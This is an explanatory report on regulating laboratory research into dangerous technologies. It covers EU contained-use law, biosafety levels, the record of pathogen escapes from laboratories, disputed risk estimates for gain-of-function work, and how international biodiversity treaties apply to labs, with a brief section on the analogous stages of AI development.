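# Regulating laboratory research on dangerous technologies: the oversight of scientists and laboratory safety in biotechnology and AI

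## What does it mean to regulate research itself?

Regulating research means setting rules for what scientists do in the laboratory, before there is anything to sell. Most law on dangerous technology starts later, governing who may sell or buy a product and how they may use it. The difference matters because some research can do harm even if it never leads to a product, as when a virus infects the person studying it. The European Union has one law for research on genetically modified microbes and another for products made from them.

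The European Union's *Directive 2001/18/EC* (2001) governs the marketing of genetically modified organisms, which it defines as making them available to third parties, for payment or free. A company must send its national authority an environmental risk assessment, a plan for monitoring the organism after sale and a proposed label stating that the product contains genetically modified organisms. Authorities in other member states can object. Consent lasts at most ten years before it must be renewed. Field trials need a separate written consent. Passing a modified microbe to another laboratory for contained work does not count as marketing, so these requirements do not apply to microbes that stay in containment. The market rules for microbes may soon change. *EU nations adopt stance on biotech law overhaul*, in The Brussels Times, reports that member states agreed a negotiating position on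 an amendment in June 2026.

The European Union regulates making through *Directive 2009/41/EC* (2009), which governs "contained use", meaning work with an organism inside a facility designed to limit its contact with the outside world. Suppose a university team wants to add a gene to a dangerous virus, purely to learn what the gene does. The team must first assess the risk and assign the work to one of four classes, taking the stricter precautions if in doubt. It must notify the authority before using the premises for the first time. Work in class 3 or 4 (moderate or high risk) may not start without written consent. If the premises already have clearance for work of that kind, the authority has 45 days to decide. Otherwise it has 90. The authority must organise inspections and can later suspend the work, and the team must report any accident at once.

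The European Commission's *Report on the experience of Member States with Directive 2009/41/EC* (2026) covers 29 countries from 2022 to 2024, and none of them reported an accident. This is limited evidence that the oversight works, because only a "significant" unintended release counts as an accident, and most authorities rely on biosafety officers, the staff who oversee safety at a laboratory, to judge significance case by case. Several countries reported minor leaks, power cuts and equipment failures that were not classed as accidents. Inspectors also found laboratories that had begun work without notifying anyone, or in rooms not approved for the containment the work needed.

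The directive is also limited to modified microbes. Neither directive applies to a laboratory that keeps a modified mouse in a sealed room, although a number of member states regulate such work under national law.

### Where a government can step in

Law can act at six points between the idea for an experiment and the use of what it produces. A funder can refuse to pay for the virus team's experiment, or attach conditions to the money. An authority can require the team to get approval before the experiment begins. Once the work is under way, rules can cover the team's training, air filtration, locks and accident reports. When the team writes up its results, an editor or an official can ask it to leave out a method. If a company turns the virus into a vaccine, a regulator decides whether the vaccine may go on sale. And the law can restrict use, for instance by making it a crime to turn the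 virus into a weapon.

This subject concerns the first three: funding, permission and conduct. Publication is a borderline case. Sharing results is part of doing science, but by then the experiment is over and anything that could escape already exists. Controls on publication are also loose. According to the World Health Organization's *Questions and answers on governing dual-use research* (2026), many journals voluntarily check manuscripts for possible misuse, but practice varies and no international standard exists for weighing the risks of such work against its benefits. Controls on product release and use come too late to prevent a laboratory accident.

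Regulating research involves both deciding which experiments to permit and overseeing how they are conducted. Either can fail on its own, since a team can run an approved experiment carelessly or carefully run one that nobody should have approved. WHO's *Global guidance framework for the responsible use of the life sciences* (2022) calls for everyone in charge of funding, development, publication and application to take part in governing biological risk, and "development" there has to cover both permission and conduct.

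### Biosafety, biosecurity and the four levels

Biosafety measures prevent accidental infection or release from a laboratory, while biosecurity measures prevent theft, misuse or deliberate release of dangerous biological material or knowledge. Johannes Rath, in *International Best Practices regarding Biosafety and Biosecurity*, reduces the distinction to unintentional and intentional harm. A cabinet that draws contaminated air away from a worker's face is a biosafety measure, and a background check on the worker is a biosecurity measure. Many measures serve both purposes, such as a locked door or an inventory of the freezer, and WHO's *Laboratory biosecurity guidance* (2024) treats biosafety and biosecurity as a continuum. The two can also conflict. Rath points out that a country that restricts access to materials and know-how for security reasons can damage public health and biosafety in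 the country it shuts out.

"Biosafety" and "biosecurity" also have other meanings outside laboratory research, which causes confusion. In farming and conservation, "biosecurity" refers to keeping out invasive species and managing the release of modified organisms. In the Cartagena Protocol on Biosafety, a treaty, "biosafety" mainly concerns modified organisms entering the environment.

A biosafety level is a graded set of containment practices and equipment. There are four, from BSL-1 to BSL-4, and each builds on the one below. A safety page from a small American college, St. Olaf College's *Risk Groups*, gives examples and a slogan for each of the four matching groups of organisms:

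- BSL-1: harmless strains of the gut bacterium *E. coli* ("Don't Drink It!").
- BSL-2: *Salmonella*, a cause of food poisoning ("Don't Touch It!").
- BSL-3: the tuberculosis bacterium, which people catch by breathing it in ("Don't Breathe It!").
- BSL-4: Ebola virus ("Don't Do It!").

Matching an organism to a level is only a starting point. Risk groups rank organisms by how severe a disease they cause, how easily it spreads and whether a vaccine or treatment exists. Rath notes that two countries can rank the same organism differently because vaccines and treatments are not equally available everywhere. A laboratory may also handle one organism at different levels depending on the procedure, volume and concentration, according to a guide the trade magazine Lab Manager updated in September 2026. Growing litres of a bacterium, for example, may require a different level from looking at a smear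 of it on a slide.

Dual-use research is research done for legitimate ends whose results could also be used to cause harm. Taken literally, this covers much of biology, so officials often use a narrower term, "dual-use research of concern", for work that someone could use to cause harm with little or no modification. In its 2022 framework, WHO acknowledged problems with the term "dual-use research" itself, including that the same research can be misused recklessly or negligently as well as deliberately. In 2024, WHO switched to "high-consequence research", which covers accidents as well as malice.

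Gain-of-function research gives an organism new or stronger properties. In the broad sense, this includes uncontroversial work such as engineering a bacterium to make insulin. The sense that matters here, and the only one WHO's 2024 guidance uses, is research that makes a pathogen more dangerous by enabling it to spread more easily, kill more often, infect a new host species or get past a vaccine. The best-known case is the H5N1 bird flu virus that scientists altered in 2011 so that it passed readily between ferrets. People in this debate often switch between the two senses, even though an argument can be sound for one and absurd for the other. US policy of July 2026 has its own narrower category, dangerous gain-of-function research (DGOF), and bars it from federal funding.

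### Kinds of rule, and whom they bind

Laboratories all over the world know the biosafety levels, but in the United States the manual that sets them out, *Biosafety in Microbiological and Biomedical Laboratories (BMBL) 6th Edition*, is a set of guidelines, not a law. The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), the federal public health agency, publishes it. Whether anyone has to follow a biosafety rule depends on what kind of rule it is. Most of the examples below come from Rose Hadshar's *An overview of standards in biosafety and biosecurity* (2023), which surveys the main rules.

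| Kind of rule | Whom it binds | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Treaty | The states that have joined it | Biological Weapons Convention (1972), which bans the development of biological weapons |
| Customary international law | States in general, without signature | Duty of prevention: reasonable care that activities at home do not cause significant harm abroad |
| Statute or regulation | Everyone in the country, public or private | US select agent regulations, on who may handle certain listed pathogens and how |
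| Funding condition | Researchers and institutions that accept the money | US framework of 2017 for research that enhances potential pandemic pathogens |
| Soft law (guidance, declarations) | Nobody, legally | WHO's laboratory biosafety manual |
| Professional code | Scientists who accept it, or whose employer makes it compulsory | Tianjin Biosecurity Guidelines for Codes of Conduct for Scientists |

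A treaty applies to individual scientists only indirectly, through whatever laws their governments pass to carry it out. EU directives work similarly, by requiring member states to write the rules into national law.

Whether a rule is a statute or a funding condition makes the largest practical difference. A statute covers private companies and hobbyists as well as universities, while a funding condition does not apply to anyone who pays for the work themselves. Hadshar slightly overstates this gap when she says that a rich person in the United States could legally build a pathogenic flu virus in a basement, provided the purpose was peaceful, because the select agent regulations apply to anyone who handles a listed pathogen. For unlisted pathogens, her point was correct when she wrote. Another weakness of funding conditions, which she also notes, is that the agency judging a project's safety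 is sometimes the one that wants to fund it.

Voluntary rules can also change behaviour, although they cannot stop a laboratory that decides to ignore them. Hadshar puts the probability at 60 percent that commercial firms followed the 1976 US guidelines on genetic engineering better than government-funded laboratories did, even though only the laboratories were required to. The biochemist Paul Berg, who helped to bring the guidelines about, believed that firms had complied better. Firms had more money and feared lawsuits more. The evidence is thin, because Hadshar spent about forty hours on the whole survey and relied on interviews, but the explanation is plausible.

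### The same stages in AI

AI research has its own versions of making, containing and using. A training run is the long computation in which a developer passes data through a model and adjusts the model's internal numbers until it performs well. When the run ends, the model exists, possibly with abilities its developer did not intend. A test environment, or sandbox, is an isolated computer system in which staff try out the model. It serves roughly the same purpose as a containment room for a virus. Internal deployment is the use of a model within the company that developed it, for example to write software, whether or not the public ever gets access. The companies of most interest are frontier AI developers, which train the most capable general-purpose models.

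All three stages can take place before release, so a law that applies only from release onward doesn't cover them. Some laws also contain a research exemption, a clause that excludes research, testing or development. Such an exemption leaves a gap in regulation unless another law covers the excluded work. The EU's rules on selling modified microbes, for example, exclude contained laboratory work because the contained-use directive covers it.

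### Asilomar, and the gap between countries

Scientists wrote the first rules for biotechnology research themselves. By the early 1970s biologists had learned to join DNA from different organisms, a technique known as recombinant DNA, and some of them worried about what they might create. In 1974 a group led by Berg asked colleagues everywhere to pause certain experiments, and Hadshar reports that laboratories observed the pause internationally. In February 1975 scientists from many countries met at the Asilomar conference centre in California and agreed that most of the work could resume, with containment matched to the estimated risk of each experiment. Some participants then helped to set up similar national rules in their own countries.

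One of the organisers told Hadshar that Russia was the only country to depart from the Asilomar recommendations, in its biological weapons programme. That claim deserves some discount because the organiser was judging their own conference. The pause is more impressive, because researchers stopped over a danger that was still hypothetical, whereas most later standards in this area came after an accident, an attack or an epidemic. But Hadshar also found that heading off legislation was one of the organisers' main aims, and that critics and supporters alike thought the resulting guidelines from the US National Institutes of Health achieved it. Asilomar is therefore fair evidence both that scientists can restrain themselves and that self-restraint can keep legislators out.

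In *Minimizing Global Catastrophic and Existential Risks from Emerging Technologies through International Law*, a 2013 law article, Grant Wilson was uneasy about leaving such judgements to scientists. He gave the example of the Large Hadron Collider, the particle accelerator near Geneva, which critics feared might endanger the Earth. Scientists from CERN, the organisation that runs the collider, assessed the risk of their own machine, and courts struggled to review such a remote scientific danger.

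Wilson's larger contribution was to treat bioengineering, nanotechnology and AI as a single legal problem. He argued that each could cause a global catastrophe, meaning serious damage to human well-being on a world scale (ten million deaths would qualify, but ten thousand would not). He also argued that countries were largely free to develop each technology without practical safeguards, because existing treaties either did not cover it or did too little about it. He proposed a new treaty for all three. He examined in detail only how existing treaties applied to bioengineering, because he was writing before the present generation of AI systems and expected the dangers of AI and nanotechnology to arise in later decades. The case for international action does not depend on his forecasts, though. The European Union gave a much more modest version of it as a reason for its contained-use directive,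 which is that a microbe that escapes in one country can reproduce, cross the border and affect neighbouring countries.

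## How often do pathogens escape from laboratories, and what could an escape cost?

Pathogens have escaped from laboratories dozens of times, and most of the known escapes made a few people ill and spread no further. *Epidemiological indicators of accidental laboratory-origin outbreaks* (Dhawan, Pan-ngum and colleagues, 2026) lists 70 escapes between 1901 and 2024, of which 56 led to cases in the community and 29 to deaths. A rarer but more worrying possibility is that a laboratory worker catches a virus that spreads easily between people and takes it home before anyone notices. No confirmed accident of that kind has started a pandemic, so anyone estimating the risk has to extrapolate from much smaller accidents. Two estimates based on the same American records differ by a factor of about 40 million.

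### Four confirmed cases

The deadliest of the well-documented escapes happened in April 1979 at a Soviet military plant in Sverdlovsk that produced anthrax for weapons. Workers removed a clogged filter from an exhaust vent and did not replace it, and the machines ran without it for several hours. Soviet officials reported 96 cases and 66 deaths, while witnesses put the deaths at about 105. The true number will probably never be known, because the KGB reportedly destroyed most of the hospital records. Officials blamed contaminated meat, and Boris Yeltsin admitted the accident thirteen years later.

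The SARS epidemic ended in July 2003, but the virus infected six more people in laboratories over the next ten months. In Singapore, a student caught it while working on West Nile virus, because SARS virus had contaminated the samples. In Taipei, a military scientist was hurrying to leave for a conference when he found a leaking waste bag. He cleaned up the leak badly, caught the virus and flew to the conference. Neither is known to have infected anyone else. The other four caught SARS at the National Institute of Virology in Beijing. Official reports trace two of those infections to a sample that a student had not properly inactivated. Another student, who did not work with SARS, travelled home by train while ill. Her mother looked after her, caught the disease and died. A hospital nurse also caught it and passed it to five more people. In all, Beijing had eleven cases and one death, and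 officials quarantined 747 people.

In 2007 foot-and-mouth virus leaked from a damaged pipe at Pirbright in southern England, where an animal-health institute shares a site with a vaccine plant. The pipe carried waste from the plant to the institute's treatment works. People at the site had known that the drains were in poor condition but had not repaired them. Floodwater and the tyres of construction vehicles then spread contaminated mud to nearby farms. The disease rarely affects people, but the outbreak infected 278 animals, led to the culling of 1,578 and cost an estimated £200 million.

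The largest escape by number of people infected began in Lanzhou, China, in the summer of 2019. A state-owned factory was making animal vaccines against brucellosis, a disease people usually catch from livestock, and treated its waste gas with expired disinfectant. The wind carried live bacteria to a veterinary institute and the surrounding neighbourhoods. By November 2020 the city's health commission had tested 68,571 people, found 10,528 cases and reported no deaths.

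Only the SARS infections clearly came from research. Sverdlovsk was a weapons plant, Lanzhou was a vaccine factory, and the leaking pipe at Pirbright carried waste from a vaccine manufacturer. Factories handle pathogens in far larger volumes than most research teams do (the Pirbright plant grew the virus in batches of thousands of litres), so these accidents are weak evidence of how much a research laboratory is likely to release. They are better evidence of what can cause a release, because a research building can also have a missing filter, stale disinfectant or a cracked drain.

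### Disputed cases and a near miss

The 1977 influenza would be by far the most important case if it was a laboratory accident. An H1N1 strain appeared in China and the Soviet Union that year and spread around the world, infecting millions of people, mostly young. Its genes closely matched strains from 1949 and 1950. A virus circulating since then should have changed a good deal, so someone had probably kept this one in a freezer. Dhawan and colleagues treat it as an accidental release, probably of a vaccine virus that researchers had not fully weakened. In *High-risk human-caused pathogen exposure events from 1975-2016*, Manheim and Lewis (2022) are nearly certain that people introduced the virus but leave open how. It could have been a deliberate release, an escape from weapons-related research, or a live-vaccine trial. In a vaccine trial, nothing would have escaped from a laboratory, so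 the genetic match is strong evidence of human involvement but much weaker evidence of a laboratory accident.

The origin of a 1995 epidemic of Venezuelan equine encephalitis, which mosquitoes carry between horses and people, is also uncertain. The epidemic caused at least 100,000 human cases and about 300 deaths in Venezuela and Colombia. The virus was identical to one used in Venezuela to make diagnostic reagents, and many investigators concluded that it had escaped. Some of them began to doubt this after a nearly unchanged strain caused outbreaks between 2000 and 2003, far from any laboratory that worked with it.

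Dhawan and colleagues report that WHO's advisory group on the origins of new pathogens considers spread from animals the best-supported explanation for how COVID-19 began. The group has not ruled out a laboratory accident, because it did not get all the information it asked for.

In one of the more alarming accidents on record, a company sent out kits in 2004 and 2005 that contained the influenza strain behind the 1957 pandemic instead of a harmless one. The kits, meant to test whether laboratories could identify influenza strains, went to 2,750 laboratories in the United States and 3,747 elsewhere. Manheim and Lewis presume that most people under 50 had no immunity to the 1957 strain. There were no known infections.

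### What the counts include

Manheim and Lewis compiled 71 events from earlier reviews, government reports, books and news stories, but did not search systematically. Their list mixes accidents with deliberate acts, such as the anthrax letters of 2001, and includes cases in which nobody fell ill, such as the disappearance of three mice infected with plague. It leaves out infections caught while treating patients and many infections from less dangerous pathogens. The list is a useful catalogue of what can go wrong, but dividing 71 by the number of years does not give a meaningful accident rate.

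Blacksell, Dhawan and colleagues (2023) used a stricter method in *Laboratory-acquired infections and pathogen escapes worldwide between 2000 and 2021*. Two researchers separately searched a medical database and three specialist sources, in English, Chinese and German, and compared their results. They found 309 infections, eight of them fatal, and 16 escapes. Half of the infections were with *Salmonella* Typhimurium, a common cause of food poisoning, and 109 of those came from a single outbreak among students and laboratory staff across 38 US states. Only three of the 309 infections involved a pathogen in the highest risk group. Errors in procedure caused 69 percent of the infections.

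The escapes tended to involve more dangerous pathogens than the infections did. *Biorisk Management in High-Containment Laboratories*, a 2026 review, reports that three-quarters of the 16 escapes involved pathogens in risk group 3, compared with only 13 percent of the infections. With so few escapes, one or two more would noticeably change the proportion.

How many infections researchers find also depends on where they look. *Risk factors and mitigation strategies of laboratory-acquired infections* (Dhawan, Muluneh and colleagues, 2025) covered 2000 to 2024 and found 712 infections, more than twice as many as the earlier review. The three extra years can hardly explain the difference. Research laboratories accounted for 276 infections and eight deaths, and clinical laboratories, which test patients' samples, accounted for 227 infections and five deaths.

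Country comparisons are even less reliable. *Tracking the Threat, 50 Years of Laboratory-Acquired Infections* (Zavaleta-Monestel, Rojas-Chinchilla and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 234 studies and found that 89 percent of all infected people were in China, almost entirely because of Lanzhou. Yet China had only 19 reported incidents, against 162 in the United States. The American count is higher partly because many US accidents became public through freedom-of-information requests by campaigners and journalists, which are impossible in many countries.

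### Why the true rate is unknown

An accident enters these counts only if someone notices it, reports it and makes the report public, and cases drop out at every step.

Some infections have no obvious cause. Janet Parker, the last person known to have died of smallpox, was a medical photographer who worked a floor above a smallpox laboratory in Birmingham, England, in 1978. No one knows for certain how the virus reached her. Routine blood tests have also revealed past infections in laboratory workers who never knew they had been exposed.

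People who notice an accident have reasons to keep quiet. The worker may get the blame, the laboratory may lose its funding, and the government that sponsors it may be embarrassed. Few countries require laboratories to report accidents, according to Chatham House's *Laboratory accidents and biocontainment breaches*. Even a reported accident may not appear in the scientific literature. A 2019 review of medical papers had found three of the 71 events that Manheim and Lewis identified.

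The best measure of the gap between known and actual laboratory infections comes from an anonymous survey of Belgian laboratory staff covering 2007 to 2012. Three infections from that period were already public. The survey found another 74 to 95, or roughly 25 to 32 for each public one, and 19 to 26 of the newly found infections involved fairly dangerous pathogens such as tuberculosis. By comparison, *Laboratory-acquired infections in Canada from 2016 to 2021* (El Jaouhari, Striha and colleagues, 2022) describes nine incidents that led to infections, in a country with a national reporting system and more than three times as many people. The Belgian survey included hospital laboratories and covered one small country, so its ratio shouldn't be applied to every other country's count, but it is a reason to doubt low official figures.

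Genetic evidence also points to escapes that nobody recorded. Close relatives of a *Salmonella* strain sold to laboratories have turned up in rivers in California and Mexico and on fruit and vegetables. The strain must have escaped more than once, according to *Genomic population structure associated with repeated escape of Salmonella enterica ATCC14028s*.

Calculating an escape rate also requires the number of laboratories, which is not fully known either. King's College London's *Global BioLabs Report 2023* (2023) counted 51 BSL-4 laboratories in operation, but nobody knows how many BSL-3 laboratories exist. Merler, Ajelli and colleagues (2013), in *Containing the accidental laboratory escape of potential pandemic influenza viruses*, put the number at several thousand, including 1,362 in the United States.

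Under-reporting probably affects small accidents much more than large ones, because a laboratory can keep a needlestick injury quiet far more easily than an outbreak. Still, the Soviet government obscured even the Sverdlovsk outbreak for years. A rise in reports can also mean that reporting has improved. US laboratories have reported hundreds of possible releases each year since 2008, and about 1 percent of these led to an infection. Manheim and Lewis think the true number of accidents stayed level or fell over that period.

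### Multiplying the risks

The best-known attempt to estimate the danger covers only the making of bird flu viruses that spread through the air between mammals, as scientists did in the ferret experiments of 2011. Lipsitch and Inglesby (2014), in *Moratorium on Research Intended To Create Novel Potential Pandemic Pathogens*, wrote that almost all other research on infectious disease can proceed with little or no risk of an epidemic. They estimated the risk of this exception by multiplying three numbers.

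1. **The chance of a laboratory infection.** US records for 2004 to 2010 showed four infections in BSL-3 laboratories over 2,044 laboratory-years (one laboratory working for one year). That is about 0.2 percent per laboratory-year.
2. **The chance that it spreads.** Simulations and simple models put the chance that one infected worker starts a global outbreak at 5 to 60 percent. Multiplied by 0.2 percent, this gives a 0.01 to 0.1 percent chance of a pandemic per laboratory-year.
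3. **Deaths if it does.** Past influenza pandemics infected 24 to 38 percent of the world's population, which was then about 7 billion. Lipsitch and Inglesby assumed that the virus would kill between 1 and 60 percent of those infected. The upper figure is close to the death rate among known human cases of H5N1 bird flu.

The result was an expected toll of 2,000 to 1.4 million deaths per laboratory-year. There is a slip along the way. The paper gives the smallest pandemic as 2 million deaths, but its inputs produce about 17 million, and only the larger number fits the final 2,000. (At the top, the inputs give 1.6 billion deaths where the paper has 1.4 billion, which matters less.)

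An expected toll is an average, and no actual year would match it. At the low end, a pandemic would kill 17 million people in one laboratory-year out of 10,000, and the rest would pass without a pandemic.

Lipsitch and Inglesby called the calculation illustrative and listed reasons why it could be too high or too low. The laboratories doing this work take more precautions than an ordinary BSL-3 laboratory, and a virus that spreads between ferrets might not spread between people. But the 2,044 laboratory-years include BSL-2 and BSL-4 laboratories, while the four infections come from BSL-3 alone, so the BSL-3 rate must be higher than 0.2 percent. A second set of records, from laboratories at the US National Institute of Allergy and Infectious Diseases, showed three infections in 634,500 hours of work, or about 1 percent per full-time worker per year. That rate raises the expected toll to between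 10,000 and more than 10 million deaths per worker-year.

### Fouchier's answer

Ron Fouchier led one of the ferret experiments, at the Erasmus medical centre in Rotterdam. In *Studies on Influenza Virus Transmission between Ferrets* (Fouchier, 2015), he started from the same US records, adjusted them for his own laboratory, and concluded that an infection there would spread to others less than once in 33 billion years.

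| Input | Lipsitch and Inglesby | Fouchier | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Laboratory infection, per laboratory-year | 1 in 500 | 1 in 1 million | 2,000-fold |
| Spread from an infected worker | 5% to 60% | 0.00025% to 0.003% | 20,000-fold |
| Infection that spreads, per laboratory-year | 0.01% to 0.1% | At most 1 in 33 billion | About 40 million-fold |
| Deaths if it spreads | 17 million to 1.6 billion | Lower, but no figure given | Unknown |

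The chance of spread makes the largest difference. Fouchier divided it by 100 because vaccinated workers on antiviral drugs would give off less virus, and by another 100 because quarantine would cut a worker's contacts from about 100 people to one. He then halved it because the viruses had adapted to ferrets.

His estimate of the chance of infection is lower for several smaller reasons. None of the infections in the US records involved a virus, and only ten people had access to his laboratory, which together reduce the figure about 14-fold. He then divided it by 10 to account for airtight cabinets, training and working in pairs, by about 3 for vaccination, and by 5 for antiviral drugs. He acknowledged that the factor of 10 was an assumption and that there was no exact figure for how well each safety measure worked.

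Lipsitch and Inglesby (2015), in *Reply to “Studies on Influenza Virus Transmission between Ferrets”*, disputed nearly every step. Finding no viral infections in 2,044 laboratory-years does not show that the risk is tiny, because by a standard statistical rule the true rate could still be as high as 3 in 2,044, or 0.15 percent. That is hardly lower than their original figure. Many of the workers in the US records already had vaccines and prompt treatment, so subtracting those benefits again counts them twice. From clinical data, they estimated that vaccination and drugs together make an infected person five to eight times less infectious, well short of 100.

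Their most damaging objection is that some accidents bypass the precautions altogether. Quarantine works only if someone notices the exposure. In three incidents at the CDC in 2014, staff sent dangerous material out of high-containment laboratories because they believed it was harmless. The people who handled it worked elsewhere, so the airtight cabinets and vaccinated staff at the source could not protect them.

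Fouchier was right that a general rate should not be applied unchanged to an unusually careful laboratory. But even if his infection figure is correct for Rotterdam, and vaccination and drugs cut the chance of spread eightfold (the most that Lipsitch and Inglesby allowed), the expected toll still ranges from about a tenth of a death to more than a hundred deaths per laboratory-year. That is far below Lipsitch and Inglesby's original estimate, but the upper end is still a lot for one laboratory.

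The figure of 33 billion years is not credible, because the chance of a mistake in the reasoning behind it is much larger than the risk it describes. Even a one-in-a-thousand chance that Lipsitch and Inglesby's lowest estimate was right and Fouchier's was wrong would make the risk at least 1 in 10 million per laboratory-year, more than 3,000 times what he calculated. There is also little evidence for his factor of 10. King's College London's 2023 survey found little or no research showing that the extra precautions in enhanced BSL-3 laboratories make the riskiest work adequately safe.

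### Later estimates

Later analysts have mostly come closer to Lipsitch and Inglesby's view than to Fouchier's. According to *Existential Risk and Cost-Effective Biosecurity*, a detailed assessment of gain-of-function research by the consultancy Gryphon Scientific put the chance of an accidental pandemic from such work in the United States at 0.002 to 0.1 percent a year. It also estimated that an escaped natural influenza virus could kill 4 million to 80 million people. Multiplying the two ranges gives a rough 80 to 80,000 expected deaths a year. Since this range covers the whole country and Lipsitch and Inglesby's figure was for a single laboratory, Gryphon's estimate is considerably lower than theirs, but it is still far higher than Fouchier's.

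Lynn Klotz assessed 14 laboratories that were modifying bird flu viruses in this way as of 2017. *Modeling the effects of routine screening for accidental lab-acquired infections* (Cohen, Ren and colleagues, 2026) reports that he estimated a 16 percent chance that at least one of them would release a virus into the community within five years, and a 2.5 percent chance of a pandemic. That pandemic risk is about 0.04 percent per laboratory per year, which is within Lipsitch and Inglesby's range. The agreement is only mildly reassuring, because both estimates extrapolate from reported accidents at high-containment laboratories.

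Cohen and colleagues used a simulation to estimate the disputed middle step, the chance that an infected laboratory worker starts an outbreak. They modeled 20 laboratory workers and 980 people in the surrounding community, infected one worker with a virus resembling the original COVID-19 strain, and ran the model a thousand times for each set of assumptions. With no routine testing, 42 percent of the runs led to an outbreak of at least 50 people within 100 days. Testing all laboratory workers weekly lowered this to between 20 and 30 percent, depending on how accurate the tests were and how quickly infected workers went into isolation. Testing five times a week lowered it to between 12 and 19 percent.

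An outbreak of 50 is not a pandemic, and the simulated virus already spread well between people, whereas a ferret-adapted influenza virus might not. Even so, the most intensive of these programmes cut the risk by a factor of about three and a half, while Fouchier credited quarantine alone with cutting it by a factor of 100. High-containment laboratories do not routinely test workers who have no symptoms. After discussions with BSL-4 researchers, Cohen and colleagues suggest that managers may think existing precautions make such testing unnecessary, or may worry about cost and false alarms.

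## What do international agreements require of a biological laboratory?

International agreements require almost nothing of a laboratory directly. They bind governments, and most leave each government to decide what its laboratories must do. Suppose a private company adds a gene to a bird flu virus to learn whether the change helps the virus spread between mammals. The company funds the work itself, wants the results for a vaccine and never sends the virus abroad. Half a dozen binding agreements bear on this experiment, but none sets a containment level for the virus, requires anyone to approve the experiment or provides for inspections.

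### The biodiversity treaties

The treaty that most plainly covers the company's work is the 1992 Convention on Biological Diversity, which is about conserving species and ecosystems. Article 8(g) obliges governments to "regulate, manage or control the risks associated with the use and release" of certain living modified organisms. A living modified organism is any organism, including a virus, that has a new combination of genetic material made by modern biotechnology.

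Wilson argued in 2013 that modifying a virus in a laboratory is a "use" under Article 8(g). The convention does not define the word, but a later agreement under it calls such laboratory work "contained use", so Wilson's reading seems right. Wilson paid less attention to the article's requirement that the organism be likely to have environmental effects that could harm biodiversity, "taking also into account the risks to human health". A modified bird flu virus easily meets this requirement because it could kill wild birds and mammals. A modified virus that infects only people might not, since the article treats human health as an additional consideration.

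Even where Article 8(g) applies, it prescribes no specific measure. Governments need only act "as far as possible and as appropriate", and Wilson pointed out that the convention has no rules on laboratory safety, training or monitoring. The EU's contained-use directive would satisfy the article, but a much shorter law with no consent procedure or inspections arguably would too.

The article also does not cover unmodified organisms. As far as anyone knows, none of the confirmed escapes at Sverdlovsk, Beijing, Pirbright and Lanzhou involved a genetically modified pathogen, so the article would not have applied to any of them.

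The Cartagena Protocol to the Convention on Biological Diversity (2000) is more detailed, mostly about trade. Before the first shipment of a modified organism meant for release into the environment, such as seed, the exporting country must notify the importing country or require the exporter to do so. The importing country normally has 270 days to decide, and a failure to reply does not count as consent. Our company ships nothing, so this procedure does not apply to it. Even if it had bought its virus abroad, Article 6 would have exempted the purchase as an organism "destined for contained use", provided that use met the importing country's standards. Article 18's requirements for safe packaging and labelling also apply only to shipments between countries.

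### Does the Cartagena Protocol stop at the border?

Article 4 applies the protocol to "the transboundary movement, transit, handling and use" of modified organisms, where "transboundary" goes most naturally with "movement" alone. Wilson misquoted the article as covering the "transboundary development, handling, transport, use, transfer and release" of modified organisms. He reasoned that "transboundary" modified every item in the list, and so thought that the protocol as a whole was mostly limited to activities that cross a border. His list comes from Article 2, which does not use the word "transboundary" and obliges governments to ensure that those six activities take place in a way that "prevents or reduces the risks".

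The drafting history also counts against him. According to the International Union for Conservation of Nature's *Explanatory Guide to the Cartagena Protocol on Biosafety*, developing countries wanted the protocol to cover every stage of managing modified organisms, partly because many of them had no law of their own. Most developed countries wanted to limit it to cross-border movement. The final text reflects both positions. The guide lists Articles 2, 4 and 16 among the provisions with a broader scope, but warns that its classification is not definitive. Article 2 covers the company's experiment most clearly, but it is also one of the weakest articles. The guide explains that provisions like it are meant to emphasise general rules and not to create new obligations as such.

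Wilson's description of the protocol as trade-focused has more support. The European Commission (2000) also described intentional cross-border movement as the protocol's main focus. But the Commission had a reason to stress trade, because it wanted the EU to sign the protocol partly under the EU's trade powers. The European Court of Justice rejected that legal basis in 2001 and found that the protocol's main purpose was environmental.

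Article 16, on managing risk, is the best evidence that the protocol applies inside a country. One paragraph asks governments to try to ensure that any modified organism, "whether imported or locally developed", is observed for a period before it is used. Another requires "appropriate measures to prevent unintentional transboundary movements", and a virus that leaked from the company's laboratory and reached a neighbouring country would be such a movement. A third refers to the territory of the importing country, which gives some support to Wilson's view that the protocol covered only imports and exports.

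None of this makes much difference to the company, because Wilson's other objection holds. The protocol lets each government decide which risks are acceptable, and he cited official guidance that such decisions are typically political and may vary by country. That variation may be tolerable for modified crops, on which the United States and Europe have long disagreed, but it works badly for a virus that could cause a pandemic, since a release in the most lenient country could harm all the others.

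If the virus escapes, Article 17 creates a more definite duty. Once the government "knows of an occurrence" that could send the virus across a border and cause significant harm there, it must notify the countries at risk and consult them immediately. It should tell them what the organism is, roughly how much escaped, when and how. According to IUCN's guide, an accidental release from a contained facility can trigger this duty, which the government also owes to countries outside the protocol. Wilson objected that notification comes too late to prevent a catastrophe. It does come too late to prevent the first infections, but an early warning could still give other countries time to trace contacts and prepare hospitals. A more practical weakness is that the duty begins only when the government knows about the escape, and the company may not have told it.

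The protocol's members have never agreed on a containment standard. *Transit and Contained Use*, a page on the Biosafety Clearing-House, the protocol's official information site, lists the steps they have taken instead. In 2014 they invited governments to submit information about their own containment rules. In 2016 they noted that governments had published few decisions on the subject, and invited them to submit practical guidance. In 2018 they reminded one another that a field trial counts as contained use only if specific measures effectively limit the organism's contact with the environment.

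The protocol has probably had more effect indirectly. Gronvall and Rozo (2015), in *Synopsis of Biological Safety and Security Arrangements*, credit it with prompting countries to set up regulatory systems for modified organisms. If a country had no such system before, the new one could matter more to a company there than anything in Article 16.

### Paying for damage, and who has joined

A separate treaty on liability, the Nagoya–Kuala Lumpur Supplementary Protocol (2010), applies when a modified organism damages biodiversity or is sufficiently likely to do so. Governments must then require whoever controls the organism to take measures in response, as IISD's *Supplementary Protocol on Liability and Redress for LMOs Enters into Force* (2018) explains.

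The Biosafety Clearing-House's *Article 3. Scope* limits the treaty to organisms that "find their origin in a transboundary movement", including those imported for contained use. Our company made its virus in its own country, so the treaty does not cover damage there. It could cover damage in a neighbouring country after an accidental escape. But "damage" means harm to biodiversity, again taking human health into account, so an outbreak that made thousands of people ill but did not harm wildlife might not count.

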